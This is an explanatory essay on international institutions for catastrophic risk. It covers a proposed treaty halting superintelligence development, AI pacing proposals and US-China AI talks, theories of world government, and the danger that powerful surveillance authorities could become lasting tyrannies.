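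AI systems could also do the forbidden research. In August 2025, the authors thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. If models could make substantial progress by themselves, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used them, which is much harder. That may have changed. By November 2026, according to Common Dreams, Amodei was proposing a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use powerful new models to develop their successors.

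### Catching and stopping a violator

Like the earlier treaties, the draft has to pass four tests: detection, attribution, compulsion and speed. It does best on attribution. Any unauthorized training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so accusers would not have to prove what the developers intended. Each government would also be responsible for everything within its territory, even if a company had divided the work among several countries.

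Detection is less certain. Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus. While the United States and China were the Council's only members, either could block an inspection of its own sites. The proposal assumes both countries would also use their own spies and satellites, and it calls for members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

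Compelling a great power to stop would be hardest. The Council could demand extra monitoring, require a country to give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". The draft adds that self-defence may justify acting before an attack, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Such threats might work against a small country, but against the United States or China they would mean one nuclear power threatening another, and the Council could not authorize them without the accused country's vote.

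Scher and colleagues think neither power would have a good reason to cheat, because everybody loses a race to superintelligence. If every leader believed this, the agreement would need little enforcement. But enforcement has to work against a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated and the benefits of winning are real, and the draft has no reliable way to stop such a leader in Washington or Beijing.

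The treaty would work much faster than earlier ones. An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If it threw out the inspectors and put 100,000 H100s to work, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about four months. That might be long enough for other countries to respond, although years of warning were not enough in North Korea's case. Leaving AI chips in existence shortens the warning, as the proposal acknowledges. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would also lose the benefits of existing AI.

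### How the halt would end

The draft sets no date for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the alignment methods would work for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls against misuse. A single project under international monitoring might then proceed cautiously.

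These conditions would greatly reduce the pressure to race, but researchers could still make an honest mistake. They would have tested their methods only on weaker systems, and the experts could all be wrong in the same way. The result would be a Type-0 disaster, which a longer halt would make less likely but could not rule out.

The halt might also end badly. If one country's leaders came to suspect a secret project elsewhere, they would have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. Their suspicion could end the agreement even if no such project existed.

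### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They describe it as a goal to build towards, starting with steps that make AI development more transparent and increase trust between governments. They also think governments should have a plan ready in case a crisis changes their minds. This is reasonable, since Hiroshima had changed governments' minds by 1946, though the Baruch Plan still failed.

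Amodei rejects a halt even as a goal. Common Dreams quotes him as calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could bring great benefits. The objection about authoritarian states is strong against a country stopping alone, but weaker against an agreement that also binds China, unless China could cheat without being caught.

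Amodei also disagrees with the draft about how dangerous AI has to be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments. This is compatible with the draft's case for a halt, which rests on the view that developers do not know how to make superintelligence safe, however careful they are. Someone who agrees with Amodei that careful developers can succeed will naturally think decades of delay too great a sacrifice.

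### Calls to slow down in 2026

Some companies began to ask for slower progress. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. His November essay proposed laws that would require safety tests, place outside evaluators inside companies, and let regulators block dangerous models. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

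Anthropic promised that after training each model that advanced the state of the art, it would wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise wholly inadequate. If the decisive model were six generations away, these pauses would add up to only 12 weeks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked many of Amodei's proposals but told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying, which he said had supported only one federal bill, which was weak.

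The White House accord of September 2026 is also far from a halt. The Associated Press reported that the companies that signed it agreed to "self-police". They promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the promises have no legal force.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have started to talk. At a summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought this modest result might be close to the most the relationship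 would allow.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) says they differed widely on regulation, with Trump opposing global rules that might constrain AI.

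The talks resemble the first stage of the MIRI team's plan, in which governments build confidence before they accept limits. The talks include no ceiling on training, no inspectors and no penalties. China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That role would be hard to combine with a two-member council.

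Chips are another source of tension. The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology just before the Shenzhen meeting, which produced no major breakthrough. Export controls could make an agreement easier to verify by keeping chips in fewer countries. They could also make one harder to reach, because they give China reason to suspect that America mainly wants to stay ahead.

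### A ban in national law

The proposal closest to the draft is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a federal department to inspect and approve advanced models. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that the bill also calls for international agreements to prevent development elsewhere, and that some violators could face 20 years in prison. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a similar effort in Britain.

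Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the American bill would also pause the development of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the new safety rules were in force. That threshold is ten times the ceiling in the MIRI team's draft. A national law could not stop foreign developers, but it would give the United States much of the legal authority needed to carry out a treaty.

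The bill was still in committee when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Even if it passed, Trump, who has two years left in office, could veto it.

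## Whether such institutions are likely to arise in time

Governments show little sign of accepting a binding halt to superintelligence, or of giving a world authority real power over anything else. But some international relations theorists expect strong global institutions to appear eventually, whatever today's leaders want. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) brings these theories together and examines what they would mean for human survival.

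Jebari and Adler use the term "world system of governance" for global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. It could be a world state or a close union of states like the European Union. They think such a system will probably emerge, more likely within a few centuries than a few millennia. They use this prediction to defend the time of perils hypothesis, the view that extinction risk is unusually high now but will later fall permanently.

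The system Jebari and Adler propose might fall short of what Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world needs. They say little about policing individuals because they think terrorist attacks are unlikely to cause destruction on the scale of extinction. That assumption is reasonable for today's weapons, but some Type-1 vulnerabilities would make it false. The system would help most with dangers that come from rivalry between states or their failure to share a burden.

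David Thorstad doubts that uniting the world would reduce the risk enough. He argues that the American government already has reason to protect the 4 per cent of humanity who live in the United States, so a world government's incentive to prevent extinction would be only about 20 times as strong. Jebari and Adler reply that uniting the world would help mainly by freeing states from fear of one another, which would give them less reason to fight or to race for new weapons.

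### The nuclear world-government movement

The idea that technology would force the world to unite became popular after Hiroshima. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, uses the name "nuclear one-worldism" for the view that nuclear weapons changed the human situation so radically that survival requires an equally radical change in world order. He says this view dominated debate about the bomb from 1945 until about 1960. The American political writer James Burnham argued in 1947 that nuclear weapons would either destroy civilization or lead to a world empire with complete control of them. In 1951, Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism, or a single world government that held all the major weapons.

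*Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) lists four conditions that Russell thought a scientific society had to meet to avoid appalling suffering: a world government with a monopoly of military force, enough economic equality to end envy, a low birth rate everywhere, and scope for individual initiative. Russell regarded world government as the foundation for the other three.

Burnham's argument belongs to the realist tradition, whose members think states put their own security first because no higher authority protects them. It extends the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people need a government because even a weak person can kill a strong one, while states could manage without one because they were much harder to destroy. Nuclear missiles made states far more vulnerable, and Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, cites Deudney's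 comparison of states to billiard balls before the bomb and eggs after it. If states are now as fragile as people, they have the same reason to submit to a common power.

Wendt gives two reasons why this would not be enough to produce a world state. The philosopher Gregory Kavka pointed out that a state that launches a nuclear attack can expect the victim to destroy it in return. Deterrence therefore makes life without a world government tolerable, and during the Cold War both superpowers preferred it to giving up their sovereignty. The second reason is that states may have no safe way to create a world government even if all of them would benefit from one. A state that disarms first is exposed to attack by the others, because the authority that would protect it does not exist yet.

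Russell's prediction failed, since the century ended with several nuclear powers and none of his three outcomes. The movement for world government flourished before countries had large arsenals and faded while they were building them. Scholars have since returned to the idea, as *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes, but governments have not. A defender of Russell could say that the world was lucky. Deudney notes that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came closer to nuclear war than people used to believe, and that smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests for years. This shows that the danger was great, but great danger does not necessarily produce a world government.

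### Mutual restraint without a world state

Deudney agrees that states can no longer protect their people by themselves, but he thinks a world state is the wrong remedy. Jebari and Adler summarize the alternative he set out in 1995 and 2019. States would demobilize, separate and slow down their most destructive weapons, so nobody could use them quickly or alone. Several independent authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the weapons that remained. Each country would keep its own government, but even the strongest would depend on the arrangement for its safety.

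In his 2024 chapter, Deudney points out that nuclear arms control has mostly limited missiles, aircraft and the places where countries may put weapons, and has hardly limited the bombs themselves. He thinks abolishing ballistic missiles deserves more attention. A ballistic missile can reach any target in less than an hour, so without them leaders would have longer to discover that an alarm was false. Deudney also discusses the writer Jonathan Schell's argument that some deterrence would survive even complete disarmament, because countries would still know how to rebuild their bombs.

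Deudney's design would require less of states than a world government would, but it would still need their consent. An authoritarian government might suspect that it would put the United States in charge, much as Soviet leaders distrusted the Baruch Plan. States might also abandon the design after agreeing to it. Deudney argues that the restraints of the Cold War began to break down around 2000 because states abandoned measures that had worked, and states would have to keep his design in place for centuries.

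The design suits weapons that only governments can build. It would do little about a pathogen that five people could make in a year, because there would be no arsenal to take apart.

### Wendt and the struggle for recognition

Wendt, a political scientist, tries to supply the motive that fear alone does not provide. He thinks people and states want recognition as well as safety. They want others to treat them as equals with rights, and to respect what makes them distinctive. His argument runs roughly as follows:

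1. States without a common authority compete for better weapons. War becomes more destructive, and it becomes more efficient to organize security on a larger scale.
2. People and groups without equal recognition struggle to get it, and suppressing them is expensive.
3. The dominant group is dissatisfied too, because respect is worth little when it comes from people the group looks down on.
4. The only arrangement that can last is therefore one that guarantees equal recognition to everyone, and only a world state could enforce this against a great power.

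Wendt expects the world to pass through five stages: a system of states, a society of states that accept one another's right to exist, a world society, collective security, and finally a world state. Countries in the world state could keep their own laws, cultures and even armies, provided a common authority could make binding decisions and organize force against an aggressor. Wendt says a completed European Union, extended to the whole planet, would qualify.

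Wendt's conclusion does not follow even if every other arrangement is unstable, since the world could move from one unstable arrangement to another for a very long time. Slavery was unstable in Wendt's sense, yet it lasted for thousands of years. The desire for recognition can also divide the world. Wendt accepts that some groups want recognition as a great power or as God's chosen people. His theory works only if they pursue these aims peacefully under a world state's authority, but a proud nation might find it humiliating to submit to that authority.

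Wendt also uses "inevitable" in a special sense, modeled on an embryo, which becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts it. A world state could be inevitable in this sense and still never exist if a nuclear war or a pandemic came first. The theory does not predict a date. Wendt guesses "100–200(?) years" but says that his argument does not depend on it. Another version of *Why a World State is Inevitable* says "within 100 years".

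### Trade, institutions and democracy

Liberal theorists of international relations expect the world to integrate more peacefully because they think trade makes war more expensive and creates a demand for bodies that can settle disputes. In 1950, the French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed pooling French and German coal and steel to make war between them "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". The political scientist Robert Keohane argued that international institutions last because they are harder to create than to maintain, and that they help states negotiate with and monitor one another. Liberals also observe that democracies rarely fight each other. Francis Fukuyama argued in 1992 that liberal democracy would spread because it satisfies human needs better than any other system.

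If trade, institutions and democracy reinforce one another, they might create a union of states so closely connected that war between them becomes practically impossible. Western Europe is an encouraging example, although its countries united after two ruinous wars and under American military protection.

Jebari and Adler support their timescale with two trends. Global trade rose from about 25 per cent of world GDP in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022, and states created new institutions such as the International Criminal Court in 2002. But most of the rise in trade came before 2008, and the United States, Russia and China do not belong to the court. Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries' political rights, reported a worldwide decline in freedom every year from 2006 to 2024. These setbacks may be temporary, but they make it risky to assume the earlier trends will continue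 for centuries.

Wendt points out that the liberal forecast of continued progress depends on states upholding their institutions, trade deepening and democracy spreading, none of which is guaranteed. The realist John Mearsheimer argues that powerful states use institutions as tools, and that other states will not give up their sovereignty to them. Jebari and Adler note, without pursuing the point, that liberals dispute this. Mearsheimer's objection is especially serious for black-ball technologies, because the institutions would have to hold when a powerful state had the most to gain by leaving. Lewis-Jones (2025) similarly complains in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security* that the liberal order has prioritized maintaining the nuclear order and has not dealt with the threat of nuclear war.

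Mearsheimer also thinks oceans make it too hard for any one country to dominate the planet. Jebari and Adler have a better answer to this argument. They point out that satellites, drones, cyberattacks and nuclear-powered fleets already let countries use force much further from home than the British Empire could.

Realist, liberal and other theories can all predict world governance, but for conflicting reasons. Burnham expected fear to unite the world, while liberals expect trust to do it. Jebari and Adler take no position on which theory is right. Because the reasons conflict and prominent realists reject the prediction, the theories support it less than a simple count would suggest.

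### Agreement, conquest and better promises

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks whether competition will push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks this happened when farmers displaced hunter-gatherers. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, but their larger numbers helped them win fights over land. A world government could keep competition under control, as could strong cooperation between states or a lasting advantage for defence that let each society ignore its rivals. Assadi doesn't assume that any of these will work.

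Countries might form a world government by agreement. Assadi notes that national elites already tend to adopt similar policies, for example on human cloning, and that a new religion or ideology could unexpectedly unite people. Someone predicting in the year 600 who would rule the Middle East would have studied the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. His main reason for doubt is that existing global bodies cannot use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power, but it cannot make a state give up a bomb. Also, no state has ever ruled the whole world.

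Conquest would require one country to become far stronger than the rest. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. He suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95 per cent. The same relative growth would take it to about 76 per cent, still an enormous lead. AI that could improve itself might produce a faster surge. But several countries might surge together. Wealth might also not be enough, because a coalition with 5 per cent of world output could resist the other 95 per cent if it had nuclear weapons. A reliable defence against nuclear missiles could remove that protection, and a smaller economic lead might then be enough. Any attempt at conquest could also start the catastrophic war that a world government is supposed to prevent.

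States might instead learn to cooperate without a world government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day so that everyone had a turn, and enforced the rules themselves. States find such cooperation harder, partly because they hide information about their strength and partly because nobody can hold them to their promises. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Both would do better to divide the disputed territory 60–40 than to fight over it. But the second country has reason to refuse if the first could use its larger share to demand more later.

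Better commitment technology might help. States could deposit large sums that they would lose by breaking a treaty, or jointly build machines that enforce it. Cryptographic methods might let them prove a fact about their weapons without revealing other secrets. However, Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers hid ways to cheat in innocent-looking software for verifying nuclear disarmament. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling bombs it had kept. It is hard to know whether future technology will help inspectors or cheats more.

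Assadi does not estimate the chance of success, but he provides a way to calculate how confident someone can be. If only these three conditions can control competition, the chance of failure is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no lasting defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Using invented figures of 60, 70 and 80 per cent for each route's chance of failure, the chance that all three fail is about 34 per cent. An estimate below 5 per cent would require fair optimism about all three, with about a 64 per cent chance of success for each, or great confidence in one of them.

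### How long the world can wait

Strong institutions will help only if civilization survives until they exist. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century at about one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, the world would have about a 69 per cent chance of lasting two centuries, the upper end of Wendt's guess. If the risk were 90 per cent per century, the chance would be 1 per cent.

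| Years until the institutions exist | Chance of surviving that long at one-in-six risk per century | Chance at 90 per cent risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 32% |
| 100 | 83% | 10% |
| 200 | 69% | 1% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 16% | Practically zero |

The world would have an even chance of surviving until the institutions arrived if they took about 380 years at the lower risk, or about 30 years at the higher risk.

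Uncertainty about the date makes the outlook better, especially when the risk is high. Suppose the institutions have the same chance of arriving each year until they do, and the average wait is 200 years. The chance that they arrive before a catastrophe is then about 73 per cent at the lower risk and 18 per cent at the higher one. About three-quarters of that 18 per cent comes from cases in which they arrive within 50 years. Someone who thinks the risk is very high should therefore care much more about whether institutions could arrive unusually early than about whether they are inevitable.

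These figures assume the risk stays constant until the institutions are complete. Partial measures could reduce it sooner, and new technologies could increase it.

### Waiting for a clear danger

Bostrom thinks that waiting until a particular danger appears before building the institutions is a poor plan, because international agreement is slow. Governments have to explain why they need an arrangement, answer objections, negotiate the details and set up the means to carry it out. By the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. The Law of the Sea convention, one of the agreements that Jebari and Adler cite as a sign of progress, took from 1973 to 1982 to negotiate and did not take effect until 1994.

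The warning could be far shorter than that. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory publishes a biology paper, and a week later a blogger explains how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. There may be no usable warning if people deny the danger until it is too late, or if governments cannot explain it without telling attackers what to do.

Reliable surveillance would also take many years to build. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he admits this would make oppression more likely. He thinks governments are improving their ability to monitor their own citizens much faster than their ability to solve global problems together. A dominant country could impose rules more quickly than countries could negotiate them, but it would need to have overwhelming power already.

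Scientists have sometimes acted faster than governments. Sundaram describes how biologists became worried in 1973 about new experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University and his colleagues called for a voluntary pause, and in 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety guidelines. Berg and his colleagues acted before anyone had come to harm, and as far as anyone knows, scientists observed the pause. But the pause was short, and the conference left biological warfare off its agenda. The Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme at about the same time.

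### Whether a disaster could provide the warning

Governments often act much faster after a disaster or a narrow escape. Wendt notes that states tried to create systems of collective security after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. Deudney describes how public fear of radioactive fallout helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Talks on a test ban had dragged on since 1958, but governments signed the treaty less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

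A disaster does not guarantee an adequate response. Covid killed millions of people, yet Jebari and Adler note that countries hoarded equipment and some spread false information about foreign vaccines. Governments adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, and left the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens to a later annex. A warning can also start a race to build the dangerous technology, as Szilard and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about atomic bombs helped to do.

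Whether such institutions arise in time depends heavily on how many serious incidents states need to see before they act, and how likely each incident is to end civilization. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states act only after three incidents, each with a 10 per cent chance of ending civilization. The world then has a 73 per cent chance of surviving all three. If two more happen while governments are negotiating, the chance falls to 59 per cent. If each incident instead has a 50 per cent chance of ending civilization, the world has about a 13 per cent chance of surviving three and a 3 per cent chance of surviving five.

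Type-2b vulnerabilities, in which many people each do a little damage, offer the best chance of a warning that civilization survives. The harm usually builds up gradually, as it did with the ozone layer, so people can see some of it while there is still time to stop. The exception is damage that appears only after a long delay, as in Bostrom's variant with CFCs.

The first few explosions from easy nukes would also be a warning, though a terrible one, since governments could still respond afterward. They would have to act very quickly, because the news would show other potential attackers that the weapon worked.

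A single release of a pathogen that could kill billions might leave no time to act. The only survivable warnings would be weaker outbreaks, failed attacks and plots that the police discovered, and people may not notice these. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, but the strain was harmless, and the authorities did not understand what had happened until years later.

With Type-2a vulnerabilities, the warning would probably be a crisis that stopped short of war. The Cuban missile crisis led to the test ban and a direct line between Washington and Moscow, but the superpowers' combined arsenals kept growing until 1986. In a race to build superintelligence, an accident with a weaker system might persuade governments to slow down, but they might not have that chance if the first serious failure involved a system they could not stop.

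A Type-0 accident that destroyed the planet would give no warning. Smaller mistakes could still show that scientists' methods were unreliable, as the Castle Bravo test did. They would help only if somebody recognized that another experiment could go wrong in a similar way.

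## Whether the institutions could be worse than the danger

Frightened people might agree to powers that they could never take back. An authority strong enough to stop any person or state from using a black-ball technology would also be strong enough to stop people from removing it. If a faction captured the authority, no foreign country could resist it or take in refugees. If its leaders made a mistake, the whole world would be affected at once. Bostrom accepts much of this, writing that such a world order could have a "single point of failure" and that a regime with a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

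The objection combines three claims. The first is that so much power is bad even in good hands. The second is that it could lead to lock-in, a state of affairs, such as a tyranny, that becomes practically impossible to reverse. The third is that the authority could itself cause the kind of catastrophe it was created to prevent. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival might accept a loss of privacy, but would still have to worry about the authority causing a catastrophe.

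### Power in good hands

Bostrom expects people to become more guarded and conventional if they think everything they say is on record. People with unpopular beliefs could no longer hide from an intolerant majority. A world government would also be further from its citizens than a national one, so they might see it as less legitimate, and its officials might drift away from the public interest.

People who disliked a world government's policies would have nowhere else to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* makes this point even though it supports globalization. It also warns that voters, who already know too little about their national governments, would understand a world government even less.

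These losses would come with benefits. Bostrom mentions less crime, milder punishments and an end to wars between states. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) responds to people who stress the risks of government by arguing that anarchy has risks too.

It is also unclear who should decide whether the trade is worth making. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the study of existential risk relies too heavily on the values of a small, powerful minority, such as the belief that people should maximize total happiness in the universe. They want wider public deliberation. Their argument is a good reason not to let a few experts choose, but it does not show that the public would choose differently. Bostrom's case for stronger institutions also does not depend on unusual values, because almost everyone would want to prevent the death of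 15 per cent of humanity.

### How a tyranny could last

Inspectors might search people's freezers for anthrax, and the journalist Robert Wright asks whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers or over their lives. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this "best-case thinking". His chapter "The totalitarian threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, eds., 2008), is about what happens if the institution that employs the inspectors becomes totalitarian.

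Totalitarian governments try to control nearly every part of life in order to remake their subjects. By Caplan's count, they killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He asks whether they fell because such regimes cannot last or because the world was lucky, and he thinks luck had a lot to do with it. The Nazis lost power only because they lost a war. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao starved millions of people. It softened after they died because their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

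The regimes' weakness was therefore succession, and Caplan thinks free countries were probably the main cause. Senior officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could shut out the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it would fall behind until its neighbours could overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would have neither problem, because there would be no richer, happier countries for its officials to see and no rivals to overtake it.

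A simple calculation shows how much succession matters. Suppose a regime changes leaders every 25 years and has a one-in-four chance of getting a reformer each time. It has about a 0.001 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If the chance of a reformer falls to one in a hundred, the regime's chance of lasting that long rises to 67 per cent.

Caplan doubts that better surveillance would do much to keep a tyranny in power, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The people who could change the regime were secret sceptics inside the party. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that would keep sceptics out of power, and about medicine that would let a dictator live indefinitely. This suggests that Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would do less to make a tyranny permanent than the world authority behind it. But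 constant recordings of officials' private conversations might expose many sceptics without brain scans or genetic tests.

Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if it falls to one. These are guesses, as he says, and they fit poorly with his claim that a world government will probably emerge within a few centuries. If he means a single country, and "probably" means a chance of more than half, his overall figure should be above 12 per cent. He may have had a looser union in mind.

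Other estimates are lower. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance below 1 per cent, using a highly simplified calculation. Caplan himself wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

In a note to the chapter, Caplan reports that Bostrom suggested a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan agrees that a world government would begin democratically, but says that if it later decayed, there would be no free countries left to act as a safety valve. When he previewed the chapter on Econlib (2005), a reader replied that a would-be despot would at least have no foreign enemy to justify taking more power. That would help, although despots have often used domestic enemies for the same purpose.

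### Causing the catastrophe

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that Bostrom's remedies would probably increase existential risk. An authority must stay in power to keep preventing disasters, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, blame unpopular groups for its failures, and block any invention that might strengthen its opponents. It would also want weapons that nobody else had and need powerful AI to watch everybody, so it might develop some of the technologies it was supposed to suppress.

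The history of mass killing partly supports him. Caplan notes that after three years of Khmer Rouge rule, a quarter of Cambodians had died. A world government that caused the same share of deaths worldwide would easily pass Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization. Tabarrok also cites the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than 10 per cent of humanity, but a world authority might end wars of conquest.

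His claim that the authority would seek out new weapons is less convincing. States develop weapons largely to keep up with one another, and a world authority would have no rival to keep up with. The authority's surveillance AI is a more serious problem, since the High-tech Panopticon depends on it. If the authority misjudged that AI, nobody else could correct the mistake.

Tabarrok also points out that governments often have the power to solve a problem and choose not to. Many subsidize fossil fuels when they could tax them. A world authority could stop "worse global warming", but a powerful industry might persuade it not to.

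Tyrannies are especially bad at noticing trouble, because people are afraid to report it. Caplan cites Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But once Stalin took a goal seriously, he could pursue it very effectively, as he did with the atomic bomb. A tyranny might therefore cope fairly well with a pathogen it knew about. It would be much worse at preventing a Type-0 accident, because somebody would have to question a calculation that the leadership had accepted.

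Putting even an honest authority in sole charge has mixed effects. It removes the unilateralist's curse, since one decision-maker is much less likely to take a harmful action by mistake than a group of twenty in which anyone can act alone. But if that decision-maker mistakenly banned a useful vaccine technique, nobody else could develop it. Cremer and Kemp say that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change treats the response to a hazard as a source of risk in its own right, and studies of world government should do the same.

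### Exaggerated dangers

Caplan's most frightening scenario is that people unite the world to escape a danger that was never very great. He says the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can save the world. Cremer and Kemp similarly worry about "securitisation", treating a problem as an emergency that justifies exceptional measures.

Another chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* shows how wrong such warnings can be. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder wrote that tiny factories able to build almost anything, including copies of themselves, might exist before 2020 if a large research programme began around 2010. They thought this technology would probably lead to a global war, domination by governments that possessed it, or both, before the end of the century. No such factory exists yet, so a world government founded in 2008 to deal with them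 would not have been needed for that purpose so far.

The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 blog post called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, praises Bostrom but doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had never seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors can do and found none. Hanson also applies the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law", arguing that it is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against an unlikely disaster that calls for less. He would rather make governments more competent in general, so that people could get the benefits of stronger government with fewer of the drawbacks.

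The missing trend is reassuring about the present, but Bostrom's hypothesis allows for a discovery that changes the situation within a week, and data on past weapons cannot rule that out. Cremer and Kemp suggest that stopping the dangerous technology is another way to avoid an oppressive remedy. They think researchers dismiss this option too quickly, and cite a 1976 convention that seems to have curtailed research on using the weather as a weapon. That was probably an easy case, because weather is hard to direct at a target.

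Caplan concedes that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. His disagreement with supporters of world government is therefore largely about how great the danger is.

### Would the safeguards hold?

Bostrom's argument supports only a narrow mandate, covering acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns and the gravest disputes between states. The authority would not need to control religion, taxes or ordinary crime. Such limits would help people notice if it took on other tasks. But a narrow purpose can require broad methods. If anybody could be making a pathogen, the police have to watch everybody, including biologists doing lawful work. Whoever controls the surveillance can later add to the list of forbidden acts.

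He also proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must all give permission for a surveillance system to operate, and officials see only the information they need. This makes abuse harder but can make the system less reliable. If five keyholders must approve before the police can respond to an alarm, and each wrongly refuses or fails to answer 1 per cent of the time, about 4.9 per cent of genuine plots would get through. In the earlier example with 80 attempts a year, the police would have to miss no more than about one in 76,000.

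The system could instead require any three of the five keyholders. If their errors were independent, only about one plot in 100,000 would get past them, which is good enough if little else goes wrong. However, a would-be tyrant would then need to control only three. If each keyholder had an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under the tyrant's control, the chance of losing the whole system would rise from 0.001 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. That added risk may be acceptable, but a coup or a panic could win over all five at once.

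If keyholders approved the system once a week, as Buterin suggests for AI chips, the police could respond immediately. But withholding approval for one week would expose the world to one or two attempts on average, so keyholders who discovered abuse might be too frightened to stop it.

Starting early could be another safeguard. Bostrom argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by making a hasty, more dangerous one unnecessary. Suppose a system built calmly has a 10 per cent chance of ending in tyranny, and one built in a crisis has a 40 per cent chance. Building early then reduces the risk of tyranny if the chance of a crisis that would lead to building the system is above 25 per cent.

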